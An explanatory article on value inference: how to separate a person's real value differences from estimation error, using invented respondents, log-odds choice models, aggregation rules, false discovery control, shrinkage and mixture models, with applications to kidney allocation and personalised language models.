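# When a person's inferred values differ from the group's: telling estimation error from real difference

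## How values are inferred, and why one person's estimate may stand apart

Value inference means working out what people care about, and how much, from their choices and the reasons they give. AI researchers took it up because software that acts for people, or advises those who govern them, should follow those people's priorities. They also needed an alternative to asking about priorities directly, since the answers tend to be incomplete and hypothetical. They have applied value inference to public consultations, travel choices and the allocation of donor kidneys. A related technique trains language models on human ratings.

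These methods estimate each person's values and usually the group's as well. When the two estimates occasionally differ widely, the person may hold unusual values. But she may also have answered too few questions, interpreted them differently from others, or made her decisions in a way the software cannot represent. An analyst who cannot distinguish these cases may mistake a conviction for estimation error and overrule it.

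### From behaviour to a group's values

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps: identification, estimation and aggregation. Identification determines which values are relevant to a decision. Psychologists and ethicists have made lists of human values, but these are too generic for most practical uses, and people's priorities change with circumstances. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may put safety first during a pandemic.

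Estimation then infers a set of value weights for each person, which measure how much each listed value counts in that person's choices. Liscio and colleagues want this step to draw on behaviour, meaning both choices and the justifications people offer for them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, write the weights as positive numbers that sum to one. If a person gives safety a weight of 0.7 and freedom 0.3, a policy that rates 6 on safety and 4 on freedom scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 for her. A policy that rates 2 on safety and 9 on freedom scores 4.1, so she should favour the safer one.

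Aggregation combines the individual estimates into a population aggregate, the single set of value weights that represents the whole group. How to combine them is an ethical choice. A utilitarian rule puts the aggregate closest to the majority, while an egalitarian rule minimises the distance to the person furthest from it. If nine people give safety a weight of 0.5 and a tenth gives it 0.9, the aggregate is 0.5 under the utilitarian rule and 0.7 under the egalitarian one. A person's gap is the measured distance between their estimated value weights and the population aggregate. With everyone's values unchanged, the tenth person's gap is therefore 0.4 under the utilitarian rule and 0.2 under the egalitarian one.

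An aggregate can also describe no one in the group. If half the group gives safety 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the midpoint of 0.5 is far from everybody. Something similar happened in research on kidney exchange, which matches patients with donors. According to *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), Freedman and colleagues estimated one set of scores from the pooled choices of all survey respondents, although the respondents' preferences varied greatly.

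Recent work keeps the three steps but relaxes the last one. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets people form several groups, each around an agreement its members can accept. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise estimates separate value systems for different groups. So a person far from the aggregate may belong to a sizeable minority that the aggregate hides.

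### Amber, whose values look different

Liscio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical citizen called Amber. Policy makers drafting COVID-19 rules open an online discussion where participants argue about proposals and vote on them. Software agents infer each participant's values from this activity. Amber's estimated values differ noticeably from society's, and the agent assigned to her looks into why.

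When Amber's estimated values differ from society's, the agent has three explanations to consider, each related to a different step in the process. The list of values may leave out something Amber cares about, in which case the identification step needs another look. The agent may have misread her behaviour, which is an estimation error. Or Amber may dispute that her values differ from society's at all, which calls the aggregation step into question.

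Unlike the other two, the last explanation describes an objection Amber might raise without saying what went wrong. The ten-person example suggests that the aggregation rule may be at fault, since a different one could bring the group's figure closer to hers. Liscio's dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), retells the story but changes this explanation. Amber now disagrees with parts of her own estimated preferences, and the remedy is to revisit estimation. Value classification, the detection of values in what people write, replaces aggregation as one of the three steps. The agent now checks every participant, whether or not their estimate looks unusual, which is safer because an error can also make a dissenter look typical.

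In both versions, the agent goes back to Amber. It may ask her why she voted for a particular proposal, explain how it arrived at the estimate, or show her the values it found in her arguments. The 2023 paper adds that even after this, her value system "can remain dissimilar to the aggregated value system". Amber is a thought experiment and comes with no data on how often each explanation is right. Neither version provides a way to measure how much of a gap each explanation accounts for, which would require a rule linking values to choices.

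### The standard choice model

People do not always pick the option they value more. They hesitate when two options are close, and they slip. A choice model is the assumed rule linking a person's values to the choices they make, slips included. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set out the standard one, which researchers call the Boltzmann-rational model. For a choice between options A and B it reads:

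P(A over B) = logistic( β × [V(A) − V(B)] )

V(A) is the weighted value of option A, computed like the policy scores above. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably a person picks the option they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come to pick the higher-valued option almost every time. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability.

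The same rule is easier to handle in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure, here 0.85. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and anything less likely has negative log-odds: a 40% chance comes to −0.41. Since the logistic function converts log-odds back into probabilities, the model reduces to a plain multiplication:

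log-odds of choosing A = β × [V(A) − V(B)]

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Moral Change or Noise?* to study how people would allocate kidneys. The log-odds of choosing one patient over the other are a weighted sum of the differences between them on features such as the number of child dependents or the years of life a transplant would add. Choices reveal only the product of the rationality parameter β and the scale of the values (*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, 2026), so an analyst has to fix one of them by convention. In the example that follows, β is 1 for everyone.

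### Mara's twenty answers

Mara is an invented respondent. Her questionnaire is a shortened version of the one Keswani and colleagues used, which described each patient by eight features and asked people to make 60 comparisons in a session. Mara answers 20 questions in one sitting, and only two features matter in them. In each question, she chooses whether to give one kidney to a patient with dependents or to a patient who would gain more years of life. To keep the arithmetic simple, the trade-off is the same in every question, so one number can summarize a person's answers.

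The typical person gives the kidney to the patient with dependents 70% of the time, so the population aggregate is 0.85 in log-odds. Mara does so in 8 of the 20 questions, or 40%, so her log-odds are −0.41. Her gap from the aggregate is about −1.25, calculated before rounding, which means the typical person's odds of favouring the patient with dependents are 3.5 times hers. The two log-odds also have opposite signs because, on these figures, most people let dependents outweigh the extra years, while Mara more often chooses the extra years.

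### What the gap contains

Five things can contribute to that −1.25:

gap = real difference + context mismatch + choice-model bias + occasion variation + sampling error

The gap between Mara's estimate and the population aggregate has five parts. The real difference is the distance from the aggregate to the figure we would get if we could read her values without error, under the conditions in which the group answered. The context mismatch is the change in that figure when she answers in her own circumstances and with her own understanding of the question. The choice-model bias is any further change when an analyst fits the standard choice model to an unlimited number of her answers, spread over an unlimited number of days. It is caused by misspecification, which means that the choice model or list of values cannot represent how she actually decides. The occasion variation is the change when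 all those answers come from the one afternoon on which she sat down, and the sampling error is the change when they are reduced to the 20 she gave. Each change starts where the previous one ended, so the five parts add up to the gap exactly. This treats the population aggregate as fixed, which is reasonable for sampling error when there are thousands of respondents, but less so if a fault in the questionnaire misled everyone.

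| Part of the gap | How it might arise for Mara | Does it shrink with more answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference | She gives extra years of life more weight than most people do | No |
| Context mismatch | She took "dependents" to mean young children only | No |
| Choice-model bias | She goes by something the model leaves out, such as the patient's age | No |
| Occasion variation | A conversation that morning had left her thinking about lives cut short | Only if the answers come from other sessions |
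| Sampling error | Her 20 answers happened to fall 8 to 12, and a longer run would have come out differently | Yes |

Halving the sampling error takes about four times as many answers. If Mara answered 80 questions, she would halve that term but leave the other four unchanged. With enough answers, her estimate would become very precise, but it could still be wrong.

Horter and colleagues deal with this danger in the training of language models, where people compare pairs of answers and a program infers what they value. Analysts who use one fixed rationality parameter treat every departure from a person's values as uniform noise, but cognitive biases push many answers in the same direction. The best-known example is the Linda problem. People read about a young woman with a history of activism, and most of them judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement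 than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. In the paper's default experiment, three in every four labels favour the biased answer. Fitting the standard model to these labels gives log-odds of about 1.1 in favour of the biased answer, however many labels there are. Horter and colleagues reduce the damage by having a language model flag suspect comparisons, which then count for less in training. They could test this because their datasets contain a known better and worse answer to each question, which Mara's data lacks.

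More data does just as little to fix context mismatch. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney allocation, some participants cared only whether a patient had dependents, while others gave priority to patients whose dependents were young. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use one table for how well a person thinks each option serves each value and a separate list for how much weight the person gives each value. In their example, four friends are planning a trip. One rates the private car 7 out of 7 for power, tradition and safety, and rates car sharing 1 on all three. Another does the reverse. Whatever weights these two give the values, the first will prefer the private car and the second will prefer car sharing. Software that assumed they understood the options in the same way would attribute their whole disagreement to their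 values.

Context mismatch and misspecification can overlap. If Mara counts only young children, an analyst could say that she read the question differently from the group, or that the model should have included a feature for the children's ages. Either description is acceptable, as long as the analyst counts the effect only once in the sum.

A person's answers vary enough from one occasion to another to matter. Keswani and colleagues gave 404 people the same scenarios over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the scenario was hard. Some scenarios were repeated within a single session, so this figure also includes the ordinary randomness that the choice model already allows for.

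The five-part sum assumes that Mara has a settled view for the estimate to approach. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of their less consistent participants may not yet have formed their preferences. If Mara's preference is unsettled, meaning she has no stable view on the question asked, then the real difference has no definite size and can't be recovered however many answers she gives.

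## Measuring the gap and its uncertainty

Before measuring anyone's gap, an analyst has to choose which population aggregate to measure from and what scale to use. Both choices can change who looks unusual, so it is best to make them before looking at the results.

### Which aggregate to compare with

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules belong to one family, which Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues set out in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024). For a single value, each rule in the family picks the aggregate S that makes this quantity as small as possible:

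[ |x₁ − S|^p + |x₂ − S|^p + … + |xₙ − S|^p ]^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the individual weights, and p is a number from 1 upwards. Finding S is known as lp-regression. At p = 1, the utilitarian end, S is the median of the weights. At p = 2, it is the mean. As p grows, the largest distance counts for more. At p = ∞, the egalitarian end, only the largest distance counts, and S is the midpoint between the lowest and highest weights.

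Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the family to an energy consultation in a Dutch municipality, using estimated rankings of five values for 795 residents. Cost-effectiveness was in position 2 in the utilitarian aggregate (p = 1) and position 3 in the egalitarian aggregate (p = ∞), where all five values tied. A resident who ranked cost-effectiveness last is three places from the utilitarian aggregate, while one who ranked it first is one place away. Both are two places from the egalitarian aggregate, so neither looks more unusual than the other.

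A single estimation error can also move an egalitarian aggregate a long way. In the earlier ten-person example, nine people gave safety a weight of 0.5 and the tenth gave it 0.9. Suppose the tenth person's true weight is 0.6 and the 0.9 is an estimation error. The error leaves the median at 0.5 and moves the mean from 0.51 to 0.54, but it moves the egalitarian aggregate from 0.55 to 0.7. The nine correct estimates are now 0.2 from the aggregate, as far as the wrong one. In a bigger group, the same error would move the mean less but the egalitarian aggregate just as much. In a comparison of 34 European countries, Lera-Leri and colleagues obtained an egalitarian weight of 0.58 for religiosity, which is the midpoint between Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22. The weights for the other 32 countries could be anywhere between those two without changing the result.

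*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) recommends, with good reason, an egalitarian aggregate for decisions where minorities need special care, such as whether a city should replace stairs with ramps. It recommends p = 1 for consultations with high and representative turnout. This advice concerns whose values should guide a policy. An analyst looking for estimation errors needs a reference point that errors cannot easily move, so the median is the safer choice even if the policy will rest on a different aggregate. The 0.85 in the example of Mara, the invented respondent, is a median in this sense, since it describes the typical person.

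In a divided population, a person's distance from the nearest group is also worth measuring. When Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let 876 participants in the same Dutch consultation form groups, they limited how far each would move from their own values to join one. The participants formed eight groups when the limit was the median distance between participants, and 45, many with a single member, when it was tightened to the lower quartile. Whether a person ends up alone therefore depends partly on the limit the analyst sets.

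The analyst should leave the person being compared out of the aggregate, whichever aggregate they use. Including that person pulls the aggregate towards them and makes their gap look smaller. With the mean, the tenth person's gap is 0.36 if the aggregate includes them and 0.4 if it does not. In a group of thousands, including one person hardly matters for a mean or a median. It always matters for an egalitarian aggregate, where including the tenth person halves the gap from 0.4 to 0.2, however many others are at 0.5.

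### Which scale to use

The simplest scale is the difference between raw weights. It is easy to read and preserves the size of a disagreement. But when weights have to sum to one, each depends on which other values are included. If someone gives safety 0.5, freedom 0.3 and tradition 0.2, dropping tradition from the analysis raises safety to 0.625 and freedom to 0.375, although the person hasn't changed.

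Ratios avoid this problem. Safety counts 1.67 times as much as freedom for this person whether or not tradition is on the list. Ratios also cancel out the rationality parameter, which multiplies all of a person's weights equally. But they become unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. If the estimate for freedom falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the ratio of safety to freedom doubles, even though freedom barely matters to the person either way.

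Comparing people's values by rank order requires no units. A common measure, Kendall's tau distance, counts the pairs of values that two people put in opposite orders. It suits data that contain only rankings, but it ignores how much more weight a person gives one value than another. Two people who weight safety and freedom at 0.51 to 0.49 and 0.49 to 0.51 count as opposed, while two who weight them at 0.51 to 0.49 and 0.9 to 0.1 count as identical.

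The last option is to count the decisions on which the person and the group would differ. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a distance of this kind for building aggregates, because a consensus on values does not guarantee a consensus on decisions. It measures the practical effect of a gap, but the result depends on the options offered. Of the two policies from earlier, the first is rated 6 on safety and 4 on freedom, and the second 2 and 9. Anyone who gives safety a weight of more than about 0.56 prefers the first. People with weights of 0.6 and 0.9 therefore choose the same policy, but people with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 choose different ones, even though their weights are closer.

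Counting disagreements between actual answers also requires a baseline, because people who share the same values still answer differently some of the time. If Mara's rate is 40% and the typical person's is 70%, they would disagree on a given question 54% of the time, while two typical people would disagree 42% of the time. However, a system that always acted on the option each person values more would decide every one of these questions differently for Mara than for the typical person.

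Log-odds are a sensible scale for a questionnaire like Mara's, with one fixed trade-off, because they keep the size of the disagreement. An analyst with a longer list of values could describe the gap with ratios and use the share of decisions to judge whether it matters.

### How precise Mara's gap is

The standard error of a log-odds estimate measures how much it would typically vary from one set of answers to another. It depends only on how many times the person gave each answer, which for Mara is 8 and 12:

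standard error = √(1/8 + 1/12) = 0.46

Her estimate is 1.25 below the aggregate, or about 2.7 standard errors (a z score of −2.7). The 95% interval for the gap extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −2.15 to −0.36. Her underlying rate of favouring the patient with dependents could therefore plausibly be from 21% to 62%, a range that excludes the typical person's 70%. Someone whose true rate was 70% would give 8 or fewer such answers in only about one questionnaire in 200.

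The interval covers only sampling error, one of the five parts of the gap. If Mara answered many such questionnaires that same afternoon, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the figure that an unlimited number of her answers would give.

Even as a measure of sampling error, the standard error relies on the choice model being right. The formula assumes that each of the 20 answers is a separate draw with the same probability. If Mara instead thought about every other question and repeated her answer on the next, she would have given only 10 independent answers. The standard error would rise to 0.65 and the z score would shrink to −1.9, too small to pass the usual 5% test.

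The standard error is one of three common ways to get an interval. The bootstrap draws 20 answers at random from the person's 20, allowing repeats, recalculates the gap, and does this thousands of times. A posterior interval starts with a prior, which is how plausible each rate is before anyone sees the answers, and updates it with the data. The table uses a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible.

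| Method | 95% interval for Mara's gap | Result for someone who gives the same answer 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | −2.15 to −0.36 | None, because the formula divides by zero |
| Bootstrap | −2.23 to −0.44 | No spread, because every redraw is the same |
| Posterior, flat prior | −2.12 to −0.38 | A rate between 84% and just under 100% |

The choice of method makes little difference for Mara, but it matters for people with few or one-sided answers, who are also the most likely to look unusual. Only the posterior interval gives a usable result for them, and only it supports the statement that the gap has a 95% probability of being in the range. But the analyst has to defend the prior, and Hayashi (2025) warns that the choice of prior significantly affects the results in layered Bayesian models of large datasets. With the bootstrap, the analyst can include occasion variation in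 the interval by redrawing whole sessions, but this requires a person to have answered in several sessions, and Mara has answered in only one.

Keswani and colleagues' full questionnaire has eight features, so a person's gap would be eight numbers, each with its own standard error. Testing each number separately gives eight chances of a false alarm. A joint test avoids this by combining the eight numbers into one statistic, but it can miss someone who differs on a single feature. If Mara's z score were −2.7 on dependents and 0 on the other seven features, and the errors were uncorrelated, the joint statistic would be about 7.5, below the 15.5 needed for significance at the 5% level.

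### Screening a thousand people

Software that infers values will usually check everyone, which affects how to interpret a z score of −2.7. Suppose Mara is one of 1,000 respondents, 50 of whom truly differ from the aggregate. The other 950 match it exactly, and their estimates differ from it only because of sampling error. The analyst flags anyone whose z score is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which is a 5% test. If the test has 60% power, meaning that it detects 60% of those who truly differ, it will flag about 30 of the 50 and about 48 of the 950. Roughly six in ten flags are therefore wrong, even though each person who matches the aggregate had only a 5% chance of being flagged.

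*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. The older approach controls the chance of making even one false flag. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests.

Benjamini and Hochberg also gave a procedure for keeping the false discovery rate below a chosen level q. It uses each person's p-value, the chance of a score at least this extreme if their true gap were zero. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with q/m, the second with 2q/m, and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit and flags everyone up to and including that person. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent.

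The paper's example is a heart attack trial with 15 comparisons. The Bonferroni limit was 0.05/15 = 0.0033, and only three comparisons met it. The fourth smallest p-value, for a reduction in deaths, was 0.0095. Under the new procedure its limit was 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.013, so it passed.

The next table shows the average counts when these rules are applied to the 1,000 invented people. It assumes that everyone's standard error is 0.46, like Mara's, and that each of the 50 has a true gap of about 1.0, which the test detects 60% of the time.

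| Rule | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed | Is Mara flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test for each person | 30 | 48 | 20 | Yes |
| False discovery rate held to 30% | 15 | 6 | 35 | Yes, barely |
| False discovery rate held to 10% | 6 | Fewer than 1 | 44 | No |
| Bonferroni correction at 5% | 2 | Almost none | 48 | No |

The right rule depends on what happens to the people it flags. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends the false discovery rate for screening and the stricter approach for confirming a claim. If a flag only means that someone gets a few more questions, a false flag does little harm, while failing to flag someone may leave a mistake in place. Even then, as Benjamini and Hochberg point out, too many false leads burden the follow-up stage. False flags do more harm when action follows directly. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries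 with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment, which a falsely selected patient would undergo needlessly. Replacing someone's estimated values because of a flag would be closer to that case.

A false discovery rate describes the whole list of flagged people, and flags near the cut-off are less certain than the rest. In the invented population, about 29% of people with scores at least as extreme as Mara's are false flags, but among people with almost exactly her score, about half are. This fits the one-in-200 figure because people who match the aggregate are 19 times as common as people who differ, and a few of them will have a score like hers by chance. Murray and Blume (2020), in *False Discovery Rate Computation*, warn against a related confusion, which is mistaking a p-value adjusted for multiple tests for the estimated false discovery rate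 of a particular finding.

Hardly anyone's values match the aggregate exactly, so with enough answers the test would flag almost everybody. Testing whether a gap is larger than some tolerance is more useful. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) does this for groups of people, flagging groups whose error rates exceed the population average by more than a set margin while holding the false discovery rate to 10%. The end of Mara's interval closest to zero is −0.36, so the data support a gap larger than 0.3 but not one larger than 0.5.

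### Why extreme estimates move back

Even when a person is correctly flagged as different from the group, the estimated gap is too large on average. A person is more likely to pass the cut-off when sampling error pushes their estimate away from the group's, so flagged people have more errors in that direction than towards the group. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) describes this as selection bias, or regression to the mean, and geneticists call it the winner's curse.

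In the invented population, the 30 people whom the 5% test flags correctly have a true gap of about 1.0, but their estimated gaps average 1.3. The 48 people it flags wrongly have a true gap of zero, but their estimated gaps average 1.1. If all 78 answered a fresh questionnaire, their average gap in the original direction would fall from about 1.2 to about 0.4, even though nobody had changed their mind. An analyst who did not expect this drop might conclude that these people had moved toward the majority view.

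Stricter rules make the exaggeration worse. The one or two people who pass the Bonferroni cut-off would have estimates of about 2.0, twice the true figure. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases*, a genetics paper, likewise finds that the bias is most prominent when a study has weak power and an extreme threshold. Giving short questionnaires to many respondents creates both conditions.

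One remedy is to correct the scores using the distribution of everyone's scores. Tweedie's formula, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* sets it out, is:

corrected z = z + slope of log p(z)

Here p(z) is the density of scores in the whole population, or how common each score is. Extreme scores become rarer the further they are from the centre, so the correction moves them back inwards. Shrinkage, which moves an uncertain estimate towards the population average, uses the same information.

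The alternative is to flag people on one set of answers and estimate their gap on another. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes repeatedly splitting the sample in genetic studies into one part for detection and another for estimation. Mara's 20 answers could be split the same way, but an estimate from 10 answers would have a standard error of about 0.65. Collecting new answers would avoid that loss of precision, as long as the analyst estimated her gap from the new ones alone.

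## Pooling one person's answers with the population's

Shrinkage uses the other respondents' answers to correct an exaggerated estimate, without collecting new answers or setting any aside. If few people have a gap as large as −1.25, someone whose 20 answers give that estimate is more likely to have a smaller gap, exaggerated by an unrepresentative set of answers, than a larger one.

### The hierarchical model

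The usual tool is a hierarchical model. At the upper level, each person's value weights are drawn from a population distribution with a centre and a spread. At the lower level, the choice model predicts each person's answers from their own weights. The analyst fits both levels at once, using everyone's answers to estimate how much people differ. That estimate helps determine how far to trust any one person's answers.

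One number summarizes the answers of Mara, the invented respondent, so her model needs only two lines:

g ~ Normal(0, σ²)

d ~ Normal(g, s²)

Here g is the gap that an unlimited number of her answers would give, and d is the gap estimated from her 20 answers, −1.25. The standard error of that estimate, s, is 0.46. The population standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's gaps vary. Suppose σ is 0.6, so that about two-thirds of people have gaps between −0.6 and 0.6.

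By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each value of g is proportional to how common it is in the population, multiplied by how well it explains d:

exp(−g² / 2σ²) × exp(−(d − g)² / 2s²)

This product is largest where g/σ² = (d − g)/s². Solving for g gives:

g = d × σ² / (σ² + s²)

The fraction, called the shrinkage factor, is the population variance divided by the sum of the population variance and the error variance. For Mara it is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.21) = 0.63, so her estimated gap shrinks from −1.25 to −0.79. Tweedie's formula gives the same result when the population distribution is bell-shaped.

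The product is also a bell curve, with variance σ²s² / (σ² + s²). Its standard deviation, called the posterior standard deviation, is 0.36 for Mara. It equals σ² only by coincidence. Her 95% interval now runs from −1.51 to −0.08, and there is a 79% chance that her gap is larger than 0.5 in size.

Shrinkage can also change which option an estimate favours. Mara's estimated rate of choosing the patient with dependents rises from 40% to 51%, which puts her just on the majority's side. Software that acted on the pooled estimate would give the kidney to the patient with dependents, although Mara chose the other patient in 12 of her 20 answers. Under the model, there is still a 44% chance that she favours the extra years, so the software should not treat the 51% as a settled preference.

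The analyst can estimate σ from the data. Raw estimates vary because people differ and because each estimate contains sampling error, so their variance is roughly σ² plus the average squared standard error. If that variance is 0.57 and the average squared standard error is 0.21, σ² is 0.36. The amount of shrinkage depends on how many answers each person has given. With 5 answers at Mara's rate the factor would be 0.30, and with 80 it would be 0.87.

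Pooling accounts only for sampling error, so the 79% applies to Mara's real difference only if there is no context mismatch, choice-model bias or occasion variation.

### An early application to moral values

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fits a hierarchical model to answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. A typical session has 13 dilemmas, each with two outcomes that spare different characters. The model describes the characters by 18 features, such as being old or being a doctor, and gives each respondent a weight for every feature. It assumes that all respondents' weights come from one bell-shaped distribution for the whole group.

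That distribution also describes which weights go together. If people who give infants extra weight tend to do the same for pregnant women, a person's answer about infants will also shift the estimate of the weight they give pregnant women. This lets the analyst estimate more from 13 answers, but it can also attribute a view to someone on a matter they were never asked about. For a person who already looks unusual, the analyst should check which estimates are based on that person's own answers.

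To test the hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues took groups of 4 to 128 respondents, trained it on each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with two models that gave everyone the same weights and one that estimated each person alone. The hierarchical model's predictions improved as the group grew, but those of the model that estimated each person alone did not, because it didn't use other people's answers. This is good evidence that pooling helps on average. But average accuracy can rise while predictions for unusual people get worse, and Kim and colleagues treated all the respondents in a test as one group.

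### Personalised language models

Developers who adapt language models to individual users also have few answers per person. They often use a reward model, a program that scores possible outputs by how much people would like them. Personalising it requires separate weights for each user.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, propose Bayesian Pairwise Merging, which uses a library of language models, each trained on one criterion, such as coherence in a story. A user compares pairs of outputs, and the method infers how much weight the user gives each criterion. It uses the standard choice model and treats the rationality parameter as unknown. It then blends the models in proportion to the user's average posterior weights. Every user starts from the same prior, which favours no criterion and does not draw on other users' answers, so estimates shrink towards equal weights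 regardless of the population's preferences.

Shen and colleagues checked the method's 90% intervals on simulated users whose weights came from the prior itself. The intervals contained the true figure 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals based on the prior alone, with no comparisons, contained it 89.8% and 89.9% of the time. They were also slightly narrower, with an average width of 0.171, against 0.176 and 0.191 for the intervals that used comparisons. The comparisons therefore did not narrow the intervals, though they could still move their centres.

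Good coverage therefore doesn't prove that a person's answers added much information. Coverage also depends on the prior. When Shen and colleagues used a prior twice as concentrated as the one that generated the users, coverage for the weights fell to between 71% and 77%.

Dividing the posterior standard deviation by the population standard deviation shows how much a person's answers narrowed the estimate. For Mara the ratio is 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6, so her answers narrowed the range considerably. In Shen and colleagues' sensitivity tests, the intervals for the weights were still about 92–100% as wide as before any feedback. Their method had to estimate 16 to 29 weights from at most 100 comparisons, whereas all of Mara's answers concern one number.

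The same experiments show that shrinkage can make an estimate more stable but less useful to the person. After 100 comparisons, the method's weights varied less between batches of feedback than maximum-likelihood weights, which use no prior. Yet the simulated users, played by language models, preferred the outputs based on the maximum-likelihood weights, choosing them in about 72% of decided comparisons of radiology summaries and by narrower margins for image captions and stories.

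Variational reward factorisation (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*) does learn from other users. It represents each user as a bell curve in a space of preferences, whose width shows the uncertainty. A neural network turns each comparison into an estimate with its own variance. The method then averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones, much as Mara's pooled gap is a weighted average of her own estimate and the population's centre.

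The method then compares the user's bell curve with those of a fixed number of shared preference styles, such as concise or formal. Styles closer to the user's curve in centre and width get more weight. During training, a penalty pulls users' curves towards the set of styles as a whole instead of a single centre.

On three benchmarks, the method predicted choices more accurately than every alternative Lee and colleagues tried, including for users who were not in the training data. But its measure of uncertainty, the width of a user's curve, depends only on the variances of the separate estimates, not on how far apart the estimates are. Two comparisons that point in opposite directions can therefore produce as narrow a curve as two that agree. To tell whether someone's preference is unsettled, an analyst also needs to check how much the answers conflict.

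### When the population contains a minority

If a model assumes that people's values follow a single bell curve, pooling pulls every person's estimate towards the same centre. If the population contains a distinct minority, pooling pulls the estimates for all its members towards the majority's values.

Suppose nine in ten people belong to a majority that favours the patient with dependents 70% of the time, an average log-odds of 0.85. The rest belong to a minority that favours that patient 30% of the time, an average of −0.85. The standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.3 within each group but still about 0.6 over the whole population, so an analyst who fitted a single bell curve would shrink estimates about as much as before.

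A minority member who chooses the patient with dependents in 6 of 20 questions has a raw rate of 30%, exactly typical of the minority, but the single curve moves the estimate to 46%. This makes someone who clearly favours the extra years look almost indifferent. Collecting more answers from each minority member would reduce this error, but studying more members would not cancel it, because their estimates all move in the same direction.

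A mixture model avoids most of the problem by using several bell curves, one for each group. It calculates how likely the person is to belong to each group, shrinks the estimate towards each group's centre, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. The minority member's estimated rate is then 33%.

Mara is a harder case because she falls between the groups. Under the mixture model, she has a 53% chance of belonging to the minority. Her gap is probably about −1.56 if she does and about −0.38 if she does not. The weighted average is −1.00, but few people in either group have a gap of that size, so for someone like her the analyst should report both possibilities.

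To fit a mixture, the analyst has to find the types and who belongs to each at the same time. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do this for language-model users with an expectation-maximization algorithm. It alternates between calculating the probability that each person belongs to each type, given their answers, and re-estimating each type, weighting each person's answers by those probabilities. Mara's answers would count 53% towards the minority type and 47% towards the majority type. The analyst still has to choose the number of types.

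Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead cluster people, assigning each person to exactly one group. They assume that a society largely agrees on what each value means, and they learn those shared meanings together with a set of value weights for each group. They use two measures to choose the groups. Representativeness is the average share of people's stated comparisons that their group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups would disagree. Giving everyone their own group would maximize representativeness, but many of the groups would hardly differ.

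They applied the method to real choices between train routes and examined whether the groups reflected people's stated reasons for travelling, such as business or shopping. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to sequences of decisions and tests it in two simulated environments. The extended method also learns a policy, or way of acting, that suits each group's values. According to the paper, it needs more data about a new user than approaches that summarize each user in a learned profile.

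Clustering keeps a minority's values from being averaged away, but it can hide uncertainty about which group a person belongs to. The minority's weights would favour the extra years in all of Mara's questions and so match 12 of her 20 answers, while the majority's would match 8. A method that maximizes representativeness would therefore assign her to the minority, without showing that the mixture model gives this a probability of only 53%. The results differ because representativeness depends only on which option a group favours, not on how strongly the group favours it.

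### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Before relying on any of these groups, an analyst needs data that can reveal them. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is not enough, however many people take part. They consider a population in which half the people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite. If 80% of the first half choose option A in some comparison, 20% of the second half do, so A gets 50% overall. Every comparison splits evenly in this way, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

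A second answer from each person helps distinguish real differences between people from random choice. Suppose half the population favours the patient with dependents 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If each person answers the same question twice, the two answers will match 58% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone chose at random.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) generalize this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* They code the two possible answers as +1 and −1 and define persistent disagreement as the variance of people's average answers. This variance is twice the difference between how often two people disagree with each other and how often one person disagrees with themselves. In the example, the rates are 50% and 42%, so persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.50 − 0.42) = 0.16.

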